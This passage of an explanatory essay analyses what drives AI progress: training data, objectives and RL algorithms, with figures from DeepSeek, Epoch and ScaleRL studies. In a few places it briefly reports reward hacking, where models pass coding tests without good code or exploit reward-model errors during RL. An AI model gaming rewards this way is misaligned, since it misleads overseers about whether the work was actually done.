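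The overlap makes data's share of the 15-fold gain less certain. If the new data comes first, it provides a factor of 12 and the new recipe adds only a factor of 1.25. If the recipe comes first, it provides a factor of 3.7 and the data adds a factor of about 4. Data's share is 92% in the first order and 52% in the second, with an average of 72%, so data contributes more than the recipe in either order.

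### What the small runs miss

DeepSeek-V3 used roughly 300,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han think this matters for both factors. Careful data selection helps a small model a lot because it has little room for useless text, while a large model may be able to absorb almost anything. Many recipe changes help large runs more than small ones, because their main use is to keep very large runs stable and affordable, which doesn't help a run that would have been stable anyway.

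The runs were also too small to show the value of having more text. Under the 20-to-1 rule, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million weights on about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, so even the smallest collection was probably large enough. The 12-fold gain therefore comes mainly from the quality of the text and how closely it matches the tests.

Breadth may even have lowered a dataset's score. The Pile, which draws on 22 sources, including patents, legal opinions and parliamentary proceedings, did much worse than OpenWebText on OLMES. OLMES contains everyday English questions, so most of that extra material helped little. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a test of legal drafting.

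Other choices reduced the measured contribution of recipes. The fixed passage length excluded any benefit from handling long texts, and the shared tokenizer excluded gains from better tokenizers. The comparison also omits techniques that make a finished model more efficient to run. Because the 2019 recipe already used a transformer, the comparison leaves out the large gain from replacing the LSTM.

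The measurements are noisy too. Patel and Han used at least three random starting points for each scaling curve, but only one for each cell in the grid that showed additivity. The recipe from GPT-NeoX, an open model, scored below GPT-2's at the largest budget despite a lower loss on held-out web text.

The experiment also measures only how much data and recipes improved, not the money or researchers' time spent on each, and larger runs wouldn't change that. A 12-fold gain from enormous effort could represent less progress per unit of effort than a 3.7-fold gain from a handful of papers. The result makes the margin reading more plausible, since data clearly had room to improve, but it can't confirm that effort spent on data produced more progress than the same effort spent elsewhere.

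### Controlled tests on larger models

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested data at larger scales while keeping the recipe fixed. They collected 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran 416 experiments with different ways of selecting text. Their models were all standard transformers with between 412 million and 6.9 billion weights.

In models with 7 billion weights trained on 280 billion tokens, MMLU accuracy ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the details of the filter. Guessing gives 25%, so the highest score was nearly twice as far above chance as the lowest. This test used about a thousand times as much compute as the largest Patel and Han run, which makes it less likely that only tiny models benefit from selected text.

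The best filter Li and colleagues tested was a simple classifier based on pairs of neighbouring words and trained on carefully chosen examples of good and bad text. Human judgments of quality were not very useful. Li and colleagues chose their filters by test scores, so "quality" here partly means similarity to the kind of text that raises those scores.

They then trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2.6 trillion tokens. It reached 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had used 6.6 times the compute. But that factor doesn't measure the effect of better data alone, because Meta trained its model on far more text for its size, and extra training of this kind brings diminishing returns.

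Li and colleagues found that choosing a large model's training data by testing it in small, cheap runs mostly works. Across ten ways of selecting text, scores at the 7-billion-weight scale had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at the smallest scale, and of 0.96 and 0.98 with scores at the next two scales up.

For *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of web text. They made these versions by filtering the text, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite it. The choice of data changed the exponents of the scaling curves as well as their height. Some curves crossed, so the best dataset for a small run was not always the best for a large one. The ideal number of tokens per weight differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182.

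The two results are partly compatible. Li and colleagues compared test scores across about a 300-fold range of compute, whereas Ardalani and colleagues compared losses and extrapolated their curves well beyond their experiments. A correlation of 0.84 also allows for a few datasets to change rank.

Some of the extrapolated gains look implausibly large. Removing exact duplicates left 83% of the text, and the fitted curves imply that this cut the compute needed a hundredfold. One of the fits puts the irreducible loss at only 0.05, compared with 1.69 in Hoffmann's formula. That would make the test text almost perfectly predictable, so the fit probably constrains the curve poorly at large compute budgets. The crossings between curves are more believable than the exact savings. If data does change the exponent, the 12-fold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP could be much larger or smaller at the frontier.

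### Practice for the test

Millidge thinks a large part of recent progress in AI comes from training data that companies now produce for the tasks that benchmarks measure. Millidge calls this a strong Flynn effect, after the rise in average IQ scores during much of the twentieth century. Researchers still argue about how much of that rise came from greater intelligence and how much from familiarity with the kinds of questions on the tests.

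Training a model on thousands of questions similar to those on a test can teach it a real skill, though training it on the exact test questions is cheating. For example, a model can learn to fix software bugs from practice problems, and its users won't care how it learned. The improvement is misleading only if a forecaster treats it as a sign of progress on tasks that nobody prepared the model for. To measure how much the practice helps with unfamiliar kinds of work, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in the practice material and compare them on such work.

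OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* provides indirect evidence. In it, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of its base models (models that have finished pretraining but not yet had any RL) on a fixed text that OpenAI keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became much more capable. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining.

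This fits Millidge's view, since that later training depends heavily on data for particular tasks. But it also fits the view that better RL methods and more RL compute were responsible. Part of the plateau may also not be real. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures aren't corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the improvement.

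### Data made from compute

Distillation makes it hard to separate the effects of data and compute. The student model trains on text generated by a teacher model, so distillation looks like an improvement in data. But the teacher needed a great deal of compute before it could generate that text. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion weights per token, needs about 7 × 10²² FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating the text therefore takes only about 2% as much compute as training the teacher, but the total compute behind the student is large if it includes the teacher's training.

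Distillation is a cheap source of data for a company that buys access to someone else's model. In *What I learned this week*, Patel guesses that a trillion tokens might be enough to capture most of a frontier model's ability, which would cost about $25 million at the price he quotes, though he admits he has no idea whether a trillion is the right number. For the field as a whole, however, distillation spreads abilities that someone has already paid to create.

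Dwarkesh Patel, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, uses distillation as evidence that data drives progress. Citing Epoch, he writes that open models lag only about four months behind the best closed ones. He infers that training tricks must matter less than data, because followers can copy data through a public interface but can't copy the tricks that way. The short lag shows that abilities spread easily, but it is weak evidence of how the leading models gained them, because a model's outputs reflect everything that made it good, including its architecture.

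RL environments raise a similar problem. An environment is a setting where a model can act and receive a reward, such as a copy of a shopping website with a program that checks whether the model ordered the right item. Millidge counts environments as data, along with the questions and worked answers that laboratories buy from doctors, lawyers and scientists. He put the revenue of two suppliers of such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, at about $1 billion each in 2025.

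Good reinforcement-learning environments are hard to build. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Patel and AJ, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that an environment has to respond quickly, survive crashes and resist attempts to exploit it. Even a coding exercise can go wrong if the model learns to pass the tests without writing good code.

Alibaba's account of Qwen3 shows that a small count of examples can make training look more efficient than it was. One stage of its RL used fewer than 4,000 question-answer pairs, but each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its reach. Finding such questions took a lot of filtering and many trial runs. A later stage covered more than 20 subject areas, and Alibaba didn't report how many examples it used.

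The model's own attempts add much more text. If it tries each of 4,000 questions 500 times and writes 5,000 tokens per attempt, it produces 10 billion tokens, slightly more than all of OpenWebText. Dwarkesh Patel therefore describes RL as a kind of synthetic data generation, in which a lab uses compute to find the good attempts and then trains on them.

In reinforcement learning, it seems clearest to count the tasks as data, the checking program as part of the objective and the model's attempts as compute. All three are necessary. The model learns nothing from more attempts at questions it always gets right or can never solve. The rules of Go supply endless practice positions and a perfect check on the result. Office work has no such rules, so companies pay people to write tasks and marking schemes.

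### The supply of text

The web is finite, and most of it is poor training material. Li and colleagues filtered their 240 trillion tokens down to 3.8 trillion, less than 2% of the total. At 20 tokens per weight, one pass through 3.8 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's training run. One pass through all 240 trillion would take about 4,000 times as much, because the ideal compute budget grows with the square of the amount of text. At the recent growth rate of fourfold a year, an increase of that size would take about six years.

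A laboratory with a very large budget therefore can't be as selective as a university with a small one. It has to use worse text, repeat the good text or find new sources. Patel and Han note that training for dozens of passes on a small, carefully filtered set gives worse results than training on a larger set of lower average quality. Their gains also came almost entirely from better selection of existing web text. Better selection can't keep producing gains forever, even if automated researchers find better filters faster than people do.

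Synthetic data is the most important new source, and it can help. Ardalani and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite web pages as clearer prose, questions and answers, or textbook chapters. Mixtures of rewritten and original text consistently did better than either alone, though the best proportions changed with the compute budget. The developers of Kimi K2 also rewrote some of their material on mathematics and general knowledge, and this worked better than repeating the originals, according to the forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*.

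Rewriting still starts from text a person wrote, so it gets more out of existing text without adding many new facts. When a system learns from its own answers with no outside check, its mistakes can build up, as Banko and Brill saw in 2001. They trained ten versions of a classifier on a million correctly labelled words, had them label more text, and kept only the cases on which all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% when they drew on 100 million words, but fell to 95.9% at 500 million. With correct labels for a billion words, accuracy reached 98.8%.

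Patel and Han's classifiers couldn't detect a mistake that all ten shared. A program that runs code or checks a proof can catch such mistakes, so synthetic data should be more useful in programming and mathematics than in subjects where answers are hard to check. They didn't test synthetic data, and they regard its value as one of the main open questions about future pretraining.

OpenAI's figures show no sign so far that pretraining is running out of useful data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss on held-out text from OpenAI's codebase fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. These figures don't show whether the models improved as much on other kinds of writing. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher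 Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Even if the acceleration is real, we can't tell from the falling loss how much of it came from better data, since more compute or a better recipe would lower the loss too.

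## Objective functions as a driver of progress

A network can learn different things from the same data, depending on its objective. The programmer could use the 50,000 recipes to train a network to write recipes, name the cuisine or put shuffled steps back in order. Amodei's list includes the need for an objective that always leaves room for improvement, and some of the largest recent gains came from training nearly the same network with a new objective.

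### What a scalable objective needs

More compute helps only as long as a network has to learn something worthwhile to lower its loss. That places four demands on an objective:

- The network can't satisfy it with a shortcut.
- It keeps rewarding finer knowledge after the network has learned the obvious patterns.
- It is cheap to compute, because training evaluates it trillions of times.
- It is stable, so training doesn't stall or break down.

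Next-token prediction does well on all four. Its loss, known as cross-entropy, is the average of the −log₂ p scores for the T tokens of a text:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Multiplying the probabilities for all T tokens together gives the probability of the whole text, so the objective leaves no part of it out.

Suppose a recipe begins "Preheat the" and the vocabulary has only four words. The network gives each word a score, raises *e* to that score, and divides the result by the sum of all four results to get a probability.

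| Next word | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| oven | 3 | 0.66 |
| pan | 2 | 0.24 |
| grill | 1 | 0.09 |
| cat | −1 | 0.01 |

If the next word in the recipe is "pan", which the network gave a probability of 0.24, the loss is about 2 bits. Training then raises the score for "pan" in proportion to 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 and lowers every other word's score in proportion to that word's probability, so the wrong word with the highest probability has its score lowered the most.

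A network that predicts the next word gets a lower loss by learning how often each word occurs than by giving almost all the probability to the most common one. If the next word in a recipe is "oven" 70% of the time, "pan" 20% and "grill" 10%, a network that learns exactly these proportions has an average loss of 1.16 bits. One that gives "oven" a probability of 98% and the others 1% each has an average loss of 2.01 bits. To get below 1.16 bits, a network has to use the rest of the recipe, for instance to work out whether the dish is a cake or an omelette.

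The objective is also computationally efficient, because a transformer computes the loss for every token of a passage in one pass. But a network can lower the loss on text it has already seen by memorising it. The objective also gives equal weight to predicting celebrity gossip and predicting proofs, so a lower loss doesn't always mean progress on the tasks people care about.

Other common objectives fall short on at least one of the four demands.

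| Objective | What the network has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Choose a label for a picture | With 1,000 classes, a label carries at most 10 bits, and the network can ignore most of the picture |
| Contrastive | Give two views of the same item similar representations, and different items different ones | Any feature that tells the items apart is enough, so shortcuts are common |
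| Adversarial | Generate pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones | Learning breaks down when either network gets too far ahead |
| Diffusion | Restore data after random noise or masking | It preserves all the information, but lightly damaged examples are trivial and heavily damaged ones nearly hopeless |

RL rewards a result instead of a prediction. A program that checks final answers can be hard to fool, but the model gets only one reward for each complete attempt instead of a signal at every token. A fixed set of questions also stops being useful for training once the model always answers them correctly. Amodei's view that training models to reach goals scales as well as training them to predict text therefore depends on a supply of harder tasks.

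### Changing the objective and keeping the network

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced Google's T5 model, compared three pretraining objectives on the same transformer: continuing a passage from its first part, restoring a passage in which 15% of the tokens were corrupted, and putting shuffled tokens back in order. The researchers then fine-tuned each version on the same tests, including GLUE and SuperGLUE, which are collections of language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD, a set of questions about passages.

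| Pretraining objective | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE | English–German translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 80.7 | 78.0 | 65.3 | 26.9 |
| Restore corrupted tokens | 83.0 | 80.7 | 69.9 | 26.8 |
| Reorder shuffled tokens | 73.2 | 67.6 | 58.5 | 26.1 |

A poor objective significantly hurts performance. But the many versions of the restoring objective performed about equally well, and the paper recommends choosing among them mainly by how much compute they require.

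In the same paper, the choice of training text moved the SuperGLUE score between 68.0 and 73.2, about as much as switching the objective from continuing text to restoring corrupted text. Changing the attention pattern had a larger effect. A transformer that could attend only to earlier text scored 56.5, and one that could attend in both directions within its input scored 64.9, with the same number of weights and the same compute. These differences depend on which options the paper tested, but they don't support a general ranking of objective above architecture.

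InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely used model trained to follow instructions, is a stronger case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the usual objective "misaligned", because predicting the next token on a web page is different from doing what a user asks. They fine-tuned GPT-3 in three steps:

1. The model learned to imitate answers that people had written, using about 13,000 prompts.
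2. People ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings.
3. RL on 31,000 prompts trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, which has the same architecture. When both models had 175 billion weights, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. The better prompt closed part of the gap, which suggests that GPT-3 already had some ability to give the answers people prefer.

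We can't credit all of this to the new objective, because the imitation step kept the next-token loss and changed only the data. People can also prefer a model's answers without the model being more capable. RL lowered the scores on several public tests, and the team reversed most of the drop by mixing in some ordinary pretraining. The small model was better at giving people the kind of answer they had asked for, but it hadn't acquired GPT-3's knowledge.

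### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a cleaner experiment that did raise capability. DeepSeek took the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3 and trained it with RL alone, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. A program checked final answers in mathematics against known ones and ran code against test cases. The model received equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for using the required format. At each step it generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The 10,400 steps produced 5.3 million answers and took about eight days on 512 GPUs.

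The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. Many accounts, including *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), published soon after the model's release, give 71.0% instead of 77.9%. During training, the answers grew longer and the model began to check its work and try other approaches, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the format.

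The architecture stayed the same, but the experiment depended heavily on the earlier pretraining. DeepSeek says its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. RL needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a question 15.6% of the time, 16 attempts have a 93% chance of including a correct one. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 1.6%, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the question from most groups of attempts.

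Scores also jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training. So part of the gain came from longer answers, which use more compute, and the model learned to make use of that compute through training on the new objective.

### How much reasoning training is worth

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) estimated how much extra pretraining compute would produce this kind of improvement. They fitted a curve of test scores against training compute for OpenAI's ordinary GPT models, found the point on the curve that matched a reasoning model's score, and divided the compute at that point by what the corresponding ordinary model had used. OpenAI's o1, for example, did as well on hard science questions as GPT-4o would have done with about 9 times the pretraining compute. Across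 three tests and several pairs of models, their central estimate is a 10-fold gain, with a range from 1-fold to 100-fold. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts.

The estimate is rough because Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. They also ignored other improvements made over the same period, so the true gain could be larger. They say the gain on these tests may exceed the transformer's. That seems doubtful for large models, since Gundlach's team put the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 352-fold for 2023 budgets, although that number is very uncertain.

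Reasoning also moves some of the compute from training to use. In Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer, which multiplied its output by 10 to 20. If a laboratory instead used ten times the compute on pretraining, Hoffmann's rule implies that it would build a model with about 3.2 times as many weights, which would need about 3.2 times the compute per token. The reasoning model would therefore need roughly 3 to 6 times as much compute per answer as the larger model it matches. It takes much less compute to train, but a company that answers enough questions will eventually use up that saving.

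### Is predicting tokens the wrong objective?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that errors accumulate when a model generates an answer one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, a 5,000-token answer would stay on course less than 1% of the time.

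The formula is correct, but it assumes that no error can be repaired. DeepSeek-R1-Zero often writes thousands of tokens and still gets most AIME questions right. To score 77.9% with 5,000-token answers under LeCun's assumption, it would have to make fewer than one fatal error in 20,000 tokens. More likely, the model corrects many of its mistakes, and DeepSeek's published examples show it stopping to re-examine a step. This argument is strongest for tasks where a model can detect its own errors.

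LeCun also argues that a network should predict a learned summary of the missing part of an input instead of every pixel. In a video of a tree, for example, thousands of leaves move unpredictably, and a network that must predict every pixel wastes capacity on those movements. In his proposal, an encoder network turns the visible and hidden parts into lists of numbers, and a predictor tries to compute the hidden part's list from the visible part's. The encoder can omit the leaves' movements while still representing the tree.

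The network can satisfy this objective perfectly without learning anything if the encoder produces the same numbers for every input. Designers prevent this by adding, for example, a slowly changing copy of the encoder or a penalty for summaries that are too alike. Next-token prediction doesn't need such measures because the text determines the right answer.

The best evidence for LeCun's approach comes from video. In 2025, Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan simple actions, such as picking up and placing objects, for robot arms in laboratories that hadn't supplied any training data. There is much less evidence for language. LLM-JEPA, a method that LeCun and two co-authors published the same year, improved fine-tuning by adding his kind of prediction to the next-token loss. Predicting summaries looks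 promising for video and robots, but neither result shows that it could match next-token prediction on the tasks where language models are strong.

### Diffusion when text is scarce

The best objective might also depend on how much data there is. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models to predict the next token and another 100 with diffusion, all on the same transformer design. In this kind of diffusion, training hides a random share *r* of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the rest:

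L = −E[(1/r) · Σ log p(hidden token | visible tokens)]

The only change to the network was to let attention look in both directions.

Earlier studies found that diffusion models could need up to 16 times as much compute as next-token models when every token was new. But when Prabhudesai's team trained repeatedly on only 25 to 100 million tokens, diffusion models outperformed next-token models given enough compute. With 100 million tokens, next-token models reached their best performance after about 50 passes and then began to overfit, while diffusion models were still improving at 500.

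The team described this with a formula for how much fresh text E passes over U tokens are worth:

D′ = U · [1 + R · (1 − e^(−(E−1)/R))]

R measures how slowly text loses its value when repeated, and is about 15 for next-token prediction and about 500 for diffusion. Training on the same text 100 times is therefore worth about as much as training once on 16 times as much fresh text with next-token prediction, and about 91 times as much with diffusion.

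Three months later, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, traced the advantage to a different cause. They trained models with 0.6 billion weights for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens and averaged their scores on six tests:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 46.8 |
| Next-token prediction with randomly masked input | 48.0 |
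| Diffusion | 48.1 |
| Next-token prediction with stronger weight decay | 50.0 |
| Next-token prediction with dropout | 51.3 |

Masking the input gave next-token prediction almost all of diffusion's advantage. Ordinary protections against overfitting, including weight decay, which discourages large weights, helped even more. Prabhudesai and colleagues had used a weight decay of 0.1, a common default that Gao's team found too weak to stop next-token models from overfitting. Next-token prediction, the older method, may have lost because of its settings, as with the recurrent networks that Melis and his co-authors retuned.

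Gao's main comparison covers only one model size and doesn't include a diffusion model with dropout, which might do even better. For now, though, there is only weak evidence that training on scarce data requires a different objective. Stronger protection against overfitting may be enough.

### Tasks without an automatic check

A program can compute a reward for reinforcement learning (RL) by checking a sum or running a piece of code, but it can't reliably tell whether a novel is good. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because a model under training can learn to exploit their mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. If RL with program-checked rewards improves only the skills that programs can check, it will drive progress on a rather narrow set of tasks.

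Amodei's reply, in his 2026 interview with Patel, is that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. He said Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" of this kind, and compared the present stage of RL to the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when broader data brought broader ability. He expects the same as laboratories extend RL from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He gave no measurements, and he still has a little doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

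*DeepSeek-R1* contains a partial test. After R1-Zero, DeepSeek built its main model, R1, in stages and published scores after each one. The first RL stage rewarded mainly correct answers, and the final one added rewards for answers that people would find helpful. AIME and the programming site Codeforces have checkable answers, while AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use an AI judge to compare answers to open-ended requests.

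| Test | Before first RL stage | After first RL stage | Before final RL stage | After final RL stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval (%) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (%) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Rewarding correct answers raised the mathematics score of DeepSeek's model by 15 points, but one open-ended score rose by less than 6 points and the other fell by almost 4. In this model, the gains in mathematics carried over very little to open-ended tasks. Both open-ended scores rose sharply once the reward included helpfulness, although DeepSeek used that reward only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training led to reward hacking. The rise on ArenaHard, one of the two open-ended benchmarks, may overstate the improvement, since the reward model was trained on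 comparisons in ArenaHard's format.

Epoch AI's test results are more mixed. Reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts on about 90% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, usually by more than 5 percentage points. However, most of these benchmarks have checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about tasks that don't. Reasoning models were barely better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken, even though a program can easily check the location. On a test of open-ended, creative answers, several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, which probably had more training compute. Whether an answer is checkable therefore only roughly predicts where reasoning training helps.

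None of this refutes Amodei, because he expects skill to spread as training tasks become more varied, and DeepSeek trained on a narrow range. To test his claim properly, a laboratory would have to add one kind of checkable task at a time and ask experts to judge the model's novels or research plans without knowing which version wrote them. Laboratories may not need skill to spread much if they can reward such work directly. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) cites four recent papers that extend RL to rewards that no program can verify, but these may be easier to exploit.

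### A new objective, new data or a new algorithm?

Analysts of AI progress disagree about how to classify RL with checkable rewards. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it among algorithmic changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency, separately from improvements in data. Millidge counts the environments it needs as data.

Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, and let r(y) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The average reward is J = Σ p(y) · r(y). Training changes the weights in the direction that raises J:

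∇J = Σ p(y) · r(y) · ∇log p(y)

Wrong answers contribute nothing because their reward is 0. For correct answers, log p(y) is the next-token loss summed over the answer, with the sign reversed. In its simplest form, RL with a 0-or-1 reward is therefore next-token training on the model's own correct answers. The change to the weights is the same whether we describe this as a new objective or as a way of making new data. Practical algorithms add refinements. For example, DeepSeek's GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely.

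The data description fits even better once the correct answers exist. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples it had collected with R1, using ordinary next-token prediction. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that these models did better than the small models DeepSeek had tried to train directly with RL. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used distillation to train a model with 32 billion weights, with only 920 examples and 16 GPUs. RL from a base model of that size typically takes more than 10,000 examples and 64 GPUs.

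But someone has to train the first teacher, and changing the objective matters most at that stage. GRPO and the older algorithm PPO can both raise the same reward, and DeepSeek chose GRPO mainly because it uses less memory and compute. Changing the reward changes what counts as success. New questions change which skills the model practises, but don't by themselves indicate which of its answers are right.

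The checkable reward is a new objective, and GRPO is one algorithm for maximizing it. A student model trained on the finished answers improves because of better data, so crediting that improvement to a new objective as well would count it twice.

None of these categories is architecture, so reasoning models support the view that the largest recent gains came from other sources. Architecture still helped make these models practical, because generating millions of answers of up to 65,536 tokens would have taken far more memory without something like DeepSeek-V3's latent attention.

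## Which details of reinforcement learning matter

The objective determines which answers earn a reward, and the RL algorithm turns those rewards into changes to the weights. Laboratories do this in different ways, so two runs with the same model, questions and reward can end with quite different scores.

### From rewards to changes in the weights

With a 0-or-1 reward, the simplest RL algorithm, the policy gradient, learns only from correct answers. Most algorithms therefore first subtract the model's expected reward on that question. The result, called the advantage, is positive for answers that did better than expected and negative for the rest. Subtracting the expected reward makes individual updates much less noisy. It doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 and can't all rise together.

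PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO avoids that expense by comparing several answers to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of answers.
2. A checking program scores each one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread.
5. It makes every token in answers with a positive advantage more likely and every token in the others less likely, up to a limit.

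Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, so dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight. If all eight attempts had succeeded or all had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

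The last step has a limit because a run often uses the same answers for several updates, and the model has already changed by the later ones. GRPO divides each token's new probability by its old one, and normally stops pushing the token up once this ratio reaches 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60, but one with 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. DAPO, a variant from 2025, raises the upper limit to 1.28 so that unlikely tokens can gain more probability.

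According to Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, the Chinese company MiniMax found that this limit mostly excluded rare but useful words such as "wait", which a model uses when it begins to check its own reasoning. These words passed the limit after one update, so they contributed nothing to later ones. MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, caps the weight of these words but keeps them in the calculation.

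Small choices like these have been decisive before. PPO became popular because it outperformed an older algorithm, TRPO. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) traced most of that advantage to details of the code rather than to PPO's central idea. Their experiments used simulated robots, not language models.

### The ScaleRL experiments

The largest public study of these choices in language models is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion weights on about 53,000 mathematics problems. In the standard setup, each update used 16 answers to each of 48 problems. Every 100 updates, they measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training, and they fitted this curve to the results:

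R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, and C is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours. A is the ceiling, the score the run approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the score rises around that point.

Khatri and colleagues chose this S-shaped curve over the power law used for pretraining because a score can't exceed 100%. In their longest run, a power law fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted that the model would eventually reach a perfect score, while the S-curve leveled off at 64.5%. They continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and the score stayed close to the S-curve. Three repetitions of a shorter run gave ceilings within 1.5 percentage points of each other, so they treat differences of less than 2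 points as noise.

The ScaleRL recipe combines the best choices. The table gives the fitted values for the standard version and for four changes to it.

| Run | Ceiling A | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Exponent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion weights, 768 answers per update | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| 512 answers per update | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 |
| 2,048 answers per update | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
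| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Larger batches and longer answers raised the performance ceiling but slowed early improvement. Scout's ceiling was higher still, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Its larger size is probably the main reason, but Scout is also a mixture-of-experts model with different pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

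### Ceiling or speed?

Before settling on ScaleRL, the team changed one choice at a time in a simpler recipe. One of the two changes that substantially raised the ceiling was replacing DAPO's way of limiting updates with CISPO or with GSPO, which computes one ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token.

The other was to compute the network's last layer with 32-bit numbers, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. RL systems usually write answers with one program and train on them with another, and rounding makes the two programs compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. If the first gives a token a probability of 0.010 and the second gives it 0.012, the ratio is already 1.2 before any training, so the rounding error has the same effect as a real change in the model. More precise arithmetic in both programs shrinks the error.

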